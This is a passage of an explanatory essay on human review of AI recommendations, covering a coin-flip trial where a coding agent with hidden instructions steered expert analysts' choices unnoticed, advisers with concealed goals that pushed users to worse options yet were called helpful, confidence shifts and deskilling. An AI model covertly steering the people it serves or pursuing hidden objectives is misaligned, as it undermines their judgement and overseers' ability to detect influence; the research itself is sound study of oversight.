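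The same reviewers can also make both mistakes, as Dratsch's inexperienced readers did when they followed bad suggestions and departed from good ones. They could not tell from the mammogram whether a suggestion was right, and urging them to trust the software more, or less, would not have changed that.

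## Deference on judgement calls with no single right answer

Suppose a patient on blood thinners comes in after a fall, and the head scan is clear. Some doctors would keep the patient overnight and scan again, because a bleed can start late. Others would send the patient home with a relative to keep watch. If the software recommends one of these options and the doctor accepts it, nobody can score the decision as overreliance or appropriate reliance, because both options are defensible. Knowing the outcome doesn't help, since a night in hospital may have been a reasonable precaution even for a patient who would have done well at home.

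The software may still have determined what the doctor did. To find out, an experimenter can flip a coin to choose which option the AI favours, without telling the reviewers, and then compare their choices:

influence = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B.

The result is 0 if the AI's preference makes no difference and 100 percentage points if reviewers always follow it. Without the coin flip, a doctor might agree with the software only because both had responded to the same facts about the patient. The coin flip is unrelated to the patient, so if the two groups differ by more than chance would produce, the AI's preference must be the cause.

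The switch fraction and the weight of advice can also be measured without a correct answer, but only if the reviewer's initial judgement was recorded. Randomising the AI's preference works even when the reviewer had no view before seeing the AI's.

### A trial with a coin flip

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) that people usually assume experts still make the important decisions when they hand work to an AI agent. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs programs on request. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

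Each participant acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. In a task of about an hour, they worked with the agent to estimate how much the service had raised productivity and then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or stop it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report on the trial.

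Participants had to make four analytical decisions to reach the recommendation. Turner (2026) lists the two options for each in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Productivity levels, adjusted for differences between farms | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
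| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Final recommendation | Stop the service | Extend it to all farms |

Choices like these can change the answer. If enrolled farms harvested more only because their advisers persuaded them to buy more fertiliser, the service would look good on yield per hectare and much worse on yield per unit of cost, and an analyst could defend either measure.

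A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for every participant and every decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press article, the researchers put this preference in hidden instructions that also told the agent to be honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. By the formula above, the influence was 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, participants would have made the same choice either way, and the coin matched that choice half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

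When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched in 60% of cases, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This implies that they switched in only about 7% of cases when it agreed.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 35 points, so the trial is compatible with no direct effect or a large one. The estimate is less precise than the one for the four analytical decisions because each participant made only one recommendation. Participants also had more guidance by then, because they could compare their own estimate with the board's threshold. The agent's preference raised by 23 points the chance that they would recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, but this was not significant either (p = 0.110).

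The agent could still affect the recommendation through the earlier decisions. The four coin flips for those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it needs repeating, but the analytical choices do shape the estimate, which in turn shapes the recommendation. A participant could therefore ignore the agent's advice about the service and still make the recommendation that its earlier preferences favoured.

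### Persuasion, indifference or deference

The results leave open whether the agent's arguments convinced participants or participants merely went along. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and many had given up a position after the agent argued against it. This is some evidence of persuasion, but someone who had accepted a suggestion without much thought might also repeat the agent's argument afterwards because it came to mind most easily. Changing one's mind for a good reason is fine, but participants mostly heard one side because the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and the opposite coin flip would have led most of them to the opposite choice.

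Perhaps the participants didn't mind which option was chosen. If two options are both acceptable, taking the one offered saves time. This would explain why, as KIberblick reports, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. It explains less well why people abandoned positions they had already stated, unless they held them weakly. Indifference also makes sense only if the choice hardly affects the result, and these choices seem to have affected the recommendation a good deal.

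The same 39% is the best evidence of blind deference, but the true rate may be lower, because an expert can consider a suggestion and agree with it without typing anything. Participants later recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had at least registered what they chose.

The trial doesn't show how much each explanation contributed. A version in which the agent stated its preference without giving arguments would help, because if its influence stayed near 72 points, the arguments could not be contributing much. The differences between the explanations matter less to an organisation that relies on the expert's independent view, because under any of them a coin flip settled most of the analysis.

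### How far the result goes

Researchers register an analysis plan so that they can't choose the analysis after seeing the results. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points is far too large for flexible analysis to explain, but the late registration is a reason for more caution about the weaker results.

The researchers also instructed the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might state its preferences less often or argue for them less, but it would still have them. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. That is good evidence of a consistent default, but it doesn't show how hard the agent would push that default on a user.

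The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. An agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure yield. Just under a third of the participants had at most two years' experience in analysis. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change the agent's influence, but with 50 people the trial could have detected only large differences.

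The agent also brought substantial benefits. According to the same report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the comparison with people working without it was not randomised, and some of the gap may reflect differences between the people. Even so, an organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence would probably get slower work with more mistakes.

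Those benefits may depend on how people use an agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who attempted a data-science hiring test with the same agent and thought aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and check the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the heaviest delegators may have been those least able to do the work themselves.

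### Influence that people do not report

Only 15% of the participants in the coin-flip trial mentioned the agent in any of their justifications, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a position. Participants who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

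The answers do not prove that participants were unaware of the agent's influence. People who are asked to justify a choice usually give reasons for it and leave out how they came to consider it. A doctor explaining a diagnosis, for example, will point to the scan and may not mention the colleague who first noticed the bleed. The question about ownership also concerned the final recommendation, where the agent's direct influence was smallest. Still, an auditor could learn little from such answers, because they contained respectable reasons for defensible choices and usually no sign that an AI had suggested them. Turner likewise concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

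*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes another recent experiment, in which people wrote essays on contested issues, such as the death penalty, while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. Most did not notice, and many described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. Warning them beforehand made no difference. In the sample-classification experiment, by contrast, warned participants were more likely to notice the AI's errors. This may be because people can check a classification against the sample in front of them, while a one-sided suggestion may contain nothing false.

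People can also approve of advice that makes their choices worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about hypothetical financial or emotional decisions. Each decision had one option designed to be the best, so here the researchers could tell good influence from bad. Advisers with a hidden objective to promote a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants still called the two kinds of misaligned adviser helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. Some participants said without prompting that the adviser might have ulterior motives, but if a hospital surveyed its doctors about such an adviser, most would say they were satisfied.

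Professional experience may not make people's accounts of what influenced their judgement more reliable. Requarth cites an older experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated listing prices. The prices swayed both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

A reviewer's signature, written reasons and sincere assurance are therefore weak evidence of independent judgement. An organisation would learn more by randomising which option the AI favours in cases where its experts accept both, and checking whether the reviewers' decisions change with it. The paper on the trial also suggests changing the agent so that it argues for both options or asks for the user's view first.

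### Many reviewers, one model

A second opinion is valuable because the second person might have disagreed. If both people consult the same model, they may agree only because it influenced them both. Suppose experts are evenly split on a question. Five of them working independently will be unanimous about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). If a model recommends the same option to all five, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will be unanimous about 47% of the time (0.86⁵ + 0.14⁵), although nobody has learned anything new about the question.

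Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research, where researchers may use a model to help judge whether models are safe. The 91% figure for the agent without an assigned side makes the concern realistic, at least for that task.

But agents don't always converge. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. Both agents produced estimates broadly in line with the human teams'.

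The two findings are compatible because an agent that can report dozens of analyses can vary its choices, while the agent in the farming task had to choose one option for each decision. Even in the immigration study, both agents built the overall measure of support for social policy more uniformly than the human teams did.

The immigration study also found that a prompt can make analyses agree for reasons that have little to do with the model's default preferences. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The runs were fully automated, so the study didn't test whether a human reviewer would have caught the mismatch. But if a company gives all its analysts the same prompt template, one sentence in it could lead them all to the same conclusion,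 and a second analyst using that template would be a poor check on the first.

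## How reviewers lose confidence in their own judgement

The analysts in the coin-flip trial chose between two acceptable options. But when a doctor sees a bleed on a scan that the software has scored as clear, either the doctor or the software is wrong, and the doctor already has an answer. Whether the doctor sticks to it depends partly on trust in the software and partly on self-confidence.

### Weighing trust against self-confidence

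The usual account of this choice comes from research on factory control. In work published in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people hand a task to automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task themselves. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, described four experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators decided how much to use the plant's three automatic controllers and how much to do by hand.

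A statistical model that followed operators' ratings of trust and self-confidence over time, with an allowance for each operator's personal bias, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the controllers. Trust changed gradually, and the effect of a fault spread over several trials. Operators also checked the automation more often when they distrusted it.

Researchers still use a simple version of the measure. In a face-matching experiment, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own ability from 0 to 10, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

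relative trust = trust in the system − self-confidence.

Someone who rates their trust in the system 6 and their self-confidence 4 has a relative trust of 2, and should tend to defer. So should someone whose ratings are 3 and 1. Low self-confidence can therefore lead to deference even when trust is also low. *Understanding Is Key*, a paper on trust in a real-world automation system, notes that participants in the pasteurisation research turned to unreliable automation when a fault made the plant too hard to manage by hand. In the tumour-cell experiment, pathologists who felt surer of their unaided estimates gave the AI's figure less weight, which fits the same account.

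Not every test has supported it. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) asked 80 students to sort products into intact and faulty by the length of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an alarm system. The system was right 90% of the time for half of the students, which was better than they managed alone, and 70% of the time for the other half, which was worse.

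Students given the worse system rated their trust in it at 2.5 on a five-point scale, while students on average rated their trust in themselves at 3.5. Those with the worse system should have ignored it, but they partly followed it, and their sensitivity (*d′*) fell to 1.6 from the 1.8 that students had averaged alone. Those with the better system used it too little. Without feedback, their sensitivity was 2.0, not significantly better than working alone, although the system's own sensitivity was 2.6. Students who trusted their system more after training relied on it more, but self-confidence predicted neither reliance nor performance.

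Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the students treated the system as a teammate, so they gave its advice some weight however poor it was and also felt they had to contribute something themselves. This would explain why people underuse good systems and overuse bad ones. But the experiment is a weaker test of Lee and Moray's account than it may seem, because it compared different people using one rating from each, whereas Lee followed the same operators as their ratings changed. One student's 4 may mean the same as another's 3, which would hide a relationship that holds within each person.

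### What a disagreement should tell the reviewer

The account describes what people do. A short calculation shows when they would be right to do it. Let *h* be the share of cases that the reviewer gets right unaided and *a*, as before, the AI's accuracy, and assume for now that their errors are independent, so that the reviewer is no more likely to slip on a case the AI gets wrong than on any other. On a yes/no case, the two can disagree in only two ways. Either the reviewer is right and the AI is wrong, which happens in *h*(1 − *a*) of all cases, or the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong, which happens in *a*(1 − *h*). So

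P(reviewer is right | they disagree) = *h*(1 − *a*) / [*h*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *h*)].

This is above one half exactly when *h* is greater than *a*, so a reviewer with no other information should side with whichever of the two is more accurate. Lee and Moray's rule is therefore a good one, provided that trust and self-confidence match the real accuracies.

Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of cases and the software on 96%. Out of 1,000 cases, only the doctor is right in 32 and only the software is right in 192. When they disagree, the doctor is therefore right in 14% of cases (32 out of 224). If the software were right on 50% of cases, the same doctor would be right in 80% of disagreements.

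Real errors are seldom independent, because a blurred scan is hard for both the doctor and the software. Suppose the doctor and the 96% software are both wrong in 20 more cases per 1,000 than independence implies. Then there are 20 fewer cases in which only the doctor is right, leaving 12, and 20 fewer in which only the software is right, leaving 172. The doctor's chance of being right when they disagree falls below 7%. Shared errors make the less accurate party less likely to be right in a disagreement, but they don't change which party is less accurate.

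These figures are averages over all cases, and a reviewer usually knows more about the particular case. A doctor who is right 80% of the time overall may be almost certain about a large, obvious bleed. If doctors who feel this sure are right 99% of the time, and the software is still right 96% of the time in such cases, then the doctor is right in about 80% of these disagreements and should overrule the software. Self-confidence is useful because it varies from case to case in this way. A reviewer whose confidence has dropped in every case can no longer use it to tell when to overrule the software.

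The calculation also requires the AI's current accuracy, but the reviewer usually has a figure from an earlier validation study. The table shows what happens to a reviewer with 80% accuracy as the AI system deteriorates, still assuming independent errors.

| AI's actual accuracy | Share of cases with a disagreement | Chance that the reviewer is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 22% | 14% |
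| 90% | 26% | 31% |
| 60% | 44% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 100% |

A reviewer who still believes the 96% figure will assume the first row applies throughout, and will defer to the software in disagreements where the reviewer is usually right. A growing number of disagreements could mean that the software has got worse, but it could also mean that the reviewer has. If the software really were right 96% of the time, a disagreement in half of all cases would mean that the reviewer's own accuracy had fallen to 50%, no better than guessing. A reviewer who relies on the out-of-date figure can therefore reasonably come to doubt their own judgement.

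### An AI that deteriorated during the experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues put doctors in almost exactly this situation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The paper calls them physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students. Another 40% were resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 23% were experienced doctors.

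The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand to make them steadily less accurate. The sounds came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and the graph on the screen also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong. The published procedure has no step in which participants learned whether an answer was correct.

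Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half first classified the sound and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone rated their trust in the system after every fifth sound.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the deciding-first group's unaided answers. The human check therefore failed at least one of the two standards set out earlier, beating the AI and matching the unaided baseline, in every block.

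In the group that decided first, participants' unaided accuracy at hearing a murmur did not change significantly over the four blocks. But their confidence in those unaided answers, which they rated before seeing any advice on the case, fell significantly.

In the last block the AI was wrong about every sound, so a participant's accuracy was the share of recommendations they rejected. The group that decided first scored 52%, and the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. If the first group's unaided accuracy was about 80%, a round number chosen for illustration, its members abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers after seeing the AI's.

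Schlicker and colleagues predicted that deciding first would help, but in this experiment it clearly did not. The evidence that it did harm is weaker. The pattern across blocks differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.037), but a rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives the 12.5-point gap in the last block a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points. With 24 people in each group and ten sounds in the block, chance could account for much of that gap. One experiment is also weak evidence about deciding first in general, which has been studied for longer in other tasks.

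Only 12.5% of participants, three in each group, mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the share rose to 37.5%. By the arithmetic above, someone with 80% accuracy would have disagreed with the AI on about three sounds in the first block and eight in the last. A listener would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on eight sounds in ten only if the listener were right 17% of the time, far below chance. Participants should therefore have concluded from the last block that the AI was at fault, but most apparently did not.

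Participants rejected the AI's recommendations more often than its official accuracy figure of 96% justified, but still not often enough. Someone less than 96% accurate who fully believed that figure would have accepted every recommendation and scored nothing in the last block.

The paper's summary that confidence declined faster than trust refers to when the declines appeared. In the group that decided first, unaided confidence was significantly below its starting level by the third block, while trust in the AI was significantly lower only by the fourth. Judging by the published averages, the declines were similar in size. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led participants to question themselves before they questioned the AI, but they call this interpretation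 exploratory and in need of confirmation.

Fatigue, or anything else that changes over 40 heart sounds, could also have lowered participants' confidence, because they all went through the blocks in the same order. Their steady unaided accuracy is evidence against simple exhaustion, but a tired person may feel less sure without performing worse. The study had no comparison group whose AI stayed at 90% throughout, which would have settled the matter. The mismatched sound and picture could also have unsettled people in the last block, but this doesn't explain why confidence had already dropped in the third.

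The setting was artificial in other ways. Real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% in one sitting, and a doctor with a real patient can take a history or order another test. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results.

Feedback would help people tell whether their own performance or the machine's has declined, but it may not be enough to keep their trust accurate. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants learned immediately whether each answer was right while the reliability of their automated aid changed. Their trust did not follow the aid's reliability, although their performance rose and fell with it, more strongly when reliability was declining.

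### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

Many systems show a confidence score with their recommendations, and this score can influence how confident people feel about their own answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 online participants predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. For every question, they gave an answer and a confidence between 51% and 100%. In the middle stage, they gave both before seeing the AI's answer.

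The AI's stated confidence averaged 80.4%, closely matching its accuracy of 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. The average gap between their confidence and the AI's shrank while they worked with it, and stayed smaller than at the start when they later worked without it. Their accuracy did not change. It made no significant difference whether they used the AI as an adviser, had equal standing with it or only watched it decide.

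Moving closer to the AI's confidence made most participants more overconfident. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were already more confident than their accuracy justified, but less confident than the AI. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but this relationship had almost disappeared in the later stages.

Participants in the heart-sound experiment became less confident in themselves, while most in the income-prediction experiment became more confident. These results are compatible because the income AI was reliable and usually agreed with people, whereas the heart-sound AI contradicted its users more and more often. Among participants who used the income AI as an adviser, first answers matched the AI's in at least 69% of cases, and each match is a reason to feel more confident. In both experiments, people's confidence changed but their ability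 stayed the same.

The 69% agreement rate also shows that participants' errors and the AI's errors were not independent in this task. Participants were right 64% of the time and the AI 80%, so independent errors would have produced agreement in about 58% of cases. These rates imply that participants were right in roughly 24% of disagreements, compared with 31% if the errors had been independent.

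Li and colleagues point out that some highly confident participants became less confident, so the AI did not simply raise everyone's confidence. But some of that drop could have occurred without the AI, because people with extreme scores on a first measurement tend to have less extreme ones on the next. No group answered all 120 questions without the AI, and none saw an AI with a different level of confidence, so the experiment can't fully separate imitation of the AI from growing familiarity with the task.

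Feedback reduced the effect. Participants' confidence was significantly closer to the AI's in the last stage than in the first when they received no feedback, but not when they were told after every question whether they had been right. People who can see how well they are doing have less need to rely on the AI to judge how certain they should be.

### Training people to judge their own accuracy

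A person's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often they are right, so that they are correct on about 70% of the answers they feel 70% sure of. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin *b* by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

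If a doctor feels 90% sure about ten scans and is right on seven, and feels 60% sure about ten others and is right on six, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1.

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argued that overreliance can come from too little self-confidence as well as too much trust in the AI, and that designers had mostly worked on trust. They used the same income task in three studies. In the first, with 94 participants, people with poorly calibrated confidence showed more underreliance and more overreliance. This is a correlation, and being bad at the task could cause both the poor calibration and the misplaced reliance.

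The second study compared three ways of improving calibration among 241 people working without AI. One group listed reasons why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another bet up to ten coins on each answer. The third began with 20 practice questions and feedback that showed whether they tended to be overconfident or underconfident. All three groups became more accurate than a control group, but only the groups that listed reasons or received feedback were better calibrated. Listing reasons was the most mentally demanding. The control group had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups did.

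In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. About half had the feedback session beforehand. This group showed less underreliance and higher final accuracy than the others, but overreliance did not fall significantly. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often sided with whichever of the two was more confident. This helped when the AI's confidence was a good guide, but led to more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

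That last result shows that the approach is limited, because calibrating the reviewer's confidence does not correct the AI's. A doctor with perfectly calibrated confidence of 75% should still defer to software that reports 95%, and will be misled whenever that 95% is unwarranted.

The benefits may not have come from calibration. The feedback session gave people 20 extra questions with the correct answers, and they were more accurate even before they saw the AI's advice. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer on a case the AI got right as underreliance, so people who are better at the task will show less of it. Accuracy in cases where the person and the AI first disagreed, which is a stricter measure, did not differ significantly. The third study is decent evidence that practice with feedback improves decisions, but much weaker evidence that it helps people choose better between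 their own answer and the AI's.

Feedback also helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students when they had the better alarm system, raising their joint sensitivity with the system from 2.0 to 2.5, close to the system's own 2.6. With the worse system, feedback made no difference. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected feedback to work by raising trust in the system, lowering self-confidence or both, but the students' ratings showed neither change. Students with the better system and feedback ended up more confident than students had been on average when working alone.

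### When AI makes people too sure

Research on chatbots and other generative AI more often finds that users' confidence rises. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI assistance raised people's scores by about 3 points, while they overestimated their performance by about 4. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) describes the task in that experiment as logical problem-solving. It also reports its own experiment with event-planning scenarios, in which participants who took the AI's advice became more confident in their own performance.

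One explanation is that fluent answers make work feel easy. People normally take difficulty as a sign that they should check what they are doing. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes how instant, polished answers can remove that sign, especially for novices, so people accept answers they might otherwise have checked.

The two kinds of research usually measure confidence in different things, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that reviewers lose confidence. Schlicker and colleagues asked people how sure they were of a classification they had just made alone. In the chatbot experiments, people judged how well they had done with AI, so their answers reflected both their own contribution and the machine's. Wiczorek and Meyer noticed the same ambiguity in their data. A doctor could feel both surer of the final report because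 the software agrees with it and less sure of reading a scan without the software.

It is less clear whether inflated confidence carries over to other work. In the event-planning experiment, participants became surer about the scenario they had just finished but not about the others. In the income experiment, the shift in confidence persisted through 40 questions that people answered alone. Those questions were all of the same type, which may have made it easier for confidence to carry over from one to the next.

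Inflated confidence can weaken oversight even if it makes people more independent. In the income experiment, participants whose confidence was less well calibrated were less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct answers, and their final decisions were less accurate. A reviewer who feels sure of a decision made with the AI also has little reason to recheck it.

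There is less evidence from actual workplaces. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers about tasks they had done with generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. This fits Lee and Moray's account, but the workers assessed their own thinking, and a survey can't show whether self-confidence leads people to check more carefully or whether checking carefully makes them more confident.

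### Lost practice and lost skill

Over months or years, a reviewer's ability may change as well as their confidence. A doctor who usually accepts the software's answer gets less practice at reading scans, becomes worse at it, and so has more reason to defer. If the software is right 90% of the time and the doctor's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the doctor's chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 31% to 21%.

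The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to handle the rest, including the automation's failures. But operators who no longer do the work lose the skills they need to handle those failures, and they spend their days on monitoring, which is tiring. Bainbridge concluded that automation increases the need for training, since operators have to be ready for rare but important events.

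The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

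The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Sánchez accepts this only as an early warning. The study randomised neither doctors nor patients, and the two periods fell at different times of year. Patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or only became less attentive, or whether the effect lasts. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment on using AI in examinations that follow a positive stool test, also advises caution.

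A separate Norwegian trial did not find such a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations with at least one growth of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

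| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The odds ratios are adjusted for which doctor did each examination, but not for differences between patients. This adjustment removes almost all of the inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after AI, because the three who did most of the examinations in the last phase had the highest detection rates from the start. Neither group showed a significant change from before AI to after it. Some individual doctors detected more than before and others less. Taken at face value, the intervals make a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely among these doctors, but they do not rule out a smaller one.

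Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were using AI in some examinations but not others during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. This difference in design is important because a loss that appears while AI is in regular use might fade once people have to manage without it. The Polish situation is more relevant to reviewers, because a system is most likely to fail when the reviewer has grown used to having it.

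There are other reasons to doubt that the Norwegian result rules out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors detected no more with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and two years of ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. They note that the effects of AI and experience are hard to separate over such a long period.

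None of these colonoscopy studies measured confidence, so they can't show whether doctors who lose skill also come to doubt themselves. Some evidence suggests that people don't notice the loss. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did worse in a later exam without it, and did not recognise the decline. The heart-sound participants, by contrast, lost confidence while their skill stayed steady. In both cases, people could not have told from their confidence whether their ability had changed.

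## What explanations of the AI's reasoning do for the reviewer

If people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they or the AI is right, they need other evidence. The most common proposal is for the system to attach an explanation of its reasoning to each recommendation. A reviewer who sees why the software called a scan clear might then notice when the reason is bad.

### The main kinds of explanation

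Suppose the emergency department also has a program that uses the patient's record to estimate the risk of a bleed before anyone does a scan. It estimates 10% for the average patient and 30% for an 82-year-old on blood thinners.

A *feature attribution* assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to that 30%. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, which does this using only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the record, for example with a younger age or without the blood thinners, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear formula to the results and reports the inputs with the largest coefficients. The formula describes the model only for patients similar to this one. Because the copies are random, two runs can produce different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines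 this uncertainty among others.

SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the 20 points between this patient's estimate and the average. Suppose the program would give 14% if it knew only the age and 16% if it knew only about the blood thinners. Learning the age adds 4 points if it comes first (10 to 14) and 14 points if it comes second (16 to 30). SHAP takes the average:

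contribution of age = ½(14 − 10) + ½(30 − 16) = 9 points.

The same calculation for the blood thinners gives 11 points, and the two contributions add up to 20. If the program lost the age, its estimate would fall by 14 points, not the 9 attributed to age. With many inputs there are too many possible orders to try, so in practice programs approximate the average.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map. One way to make it is to cover a small square of the scan, record how much the AI's score changes, then move the square along and repeat. The brightest colours mark the squares that changed the score most when covered.

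A *counterfactual* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, without the blood thinners, the estimate would have been 14%. A one-sentence rationale might read "High risk because the patient is 82 and takes blood thinners." A language model can also write several paragraphs of reasoning before its answer, known as a chain of thought. LIME and SHAP calculate their numbers from how the model behaves, whereas a language model produces its rationale in the same way as any other text, and the rationale may not describe how the model reached the answer.

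### How an explanation could expose an error

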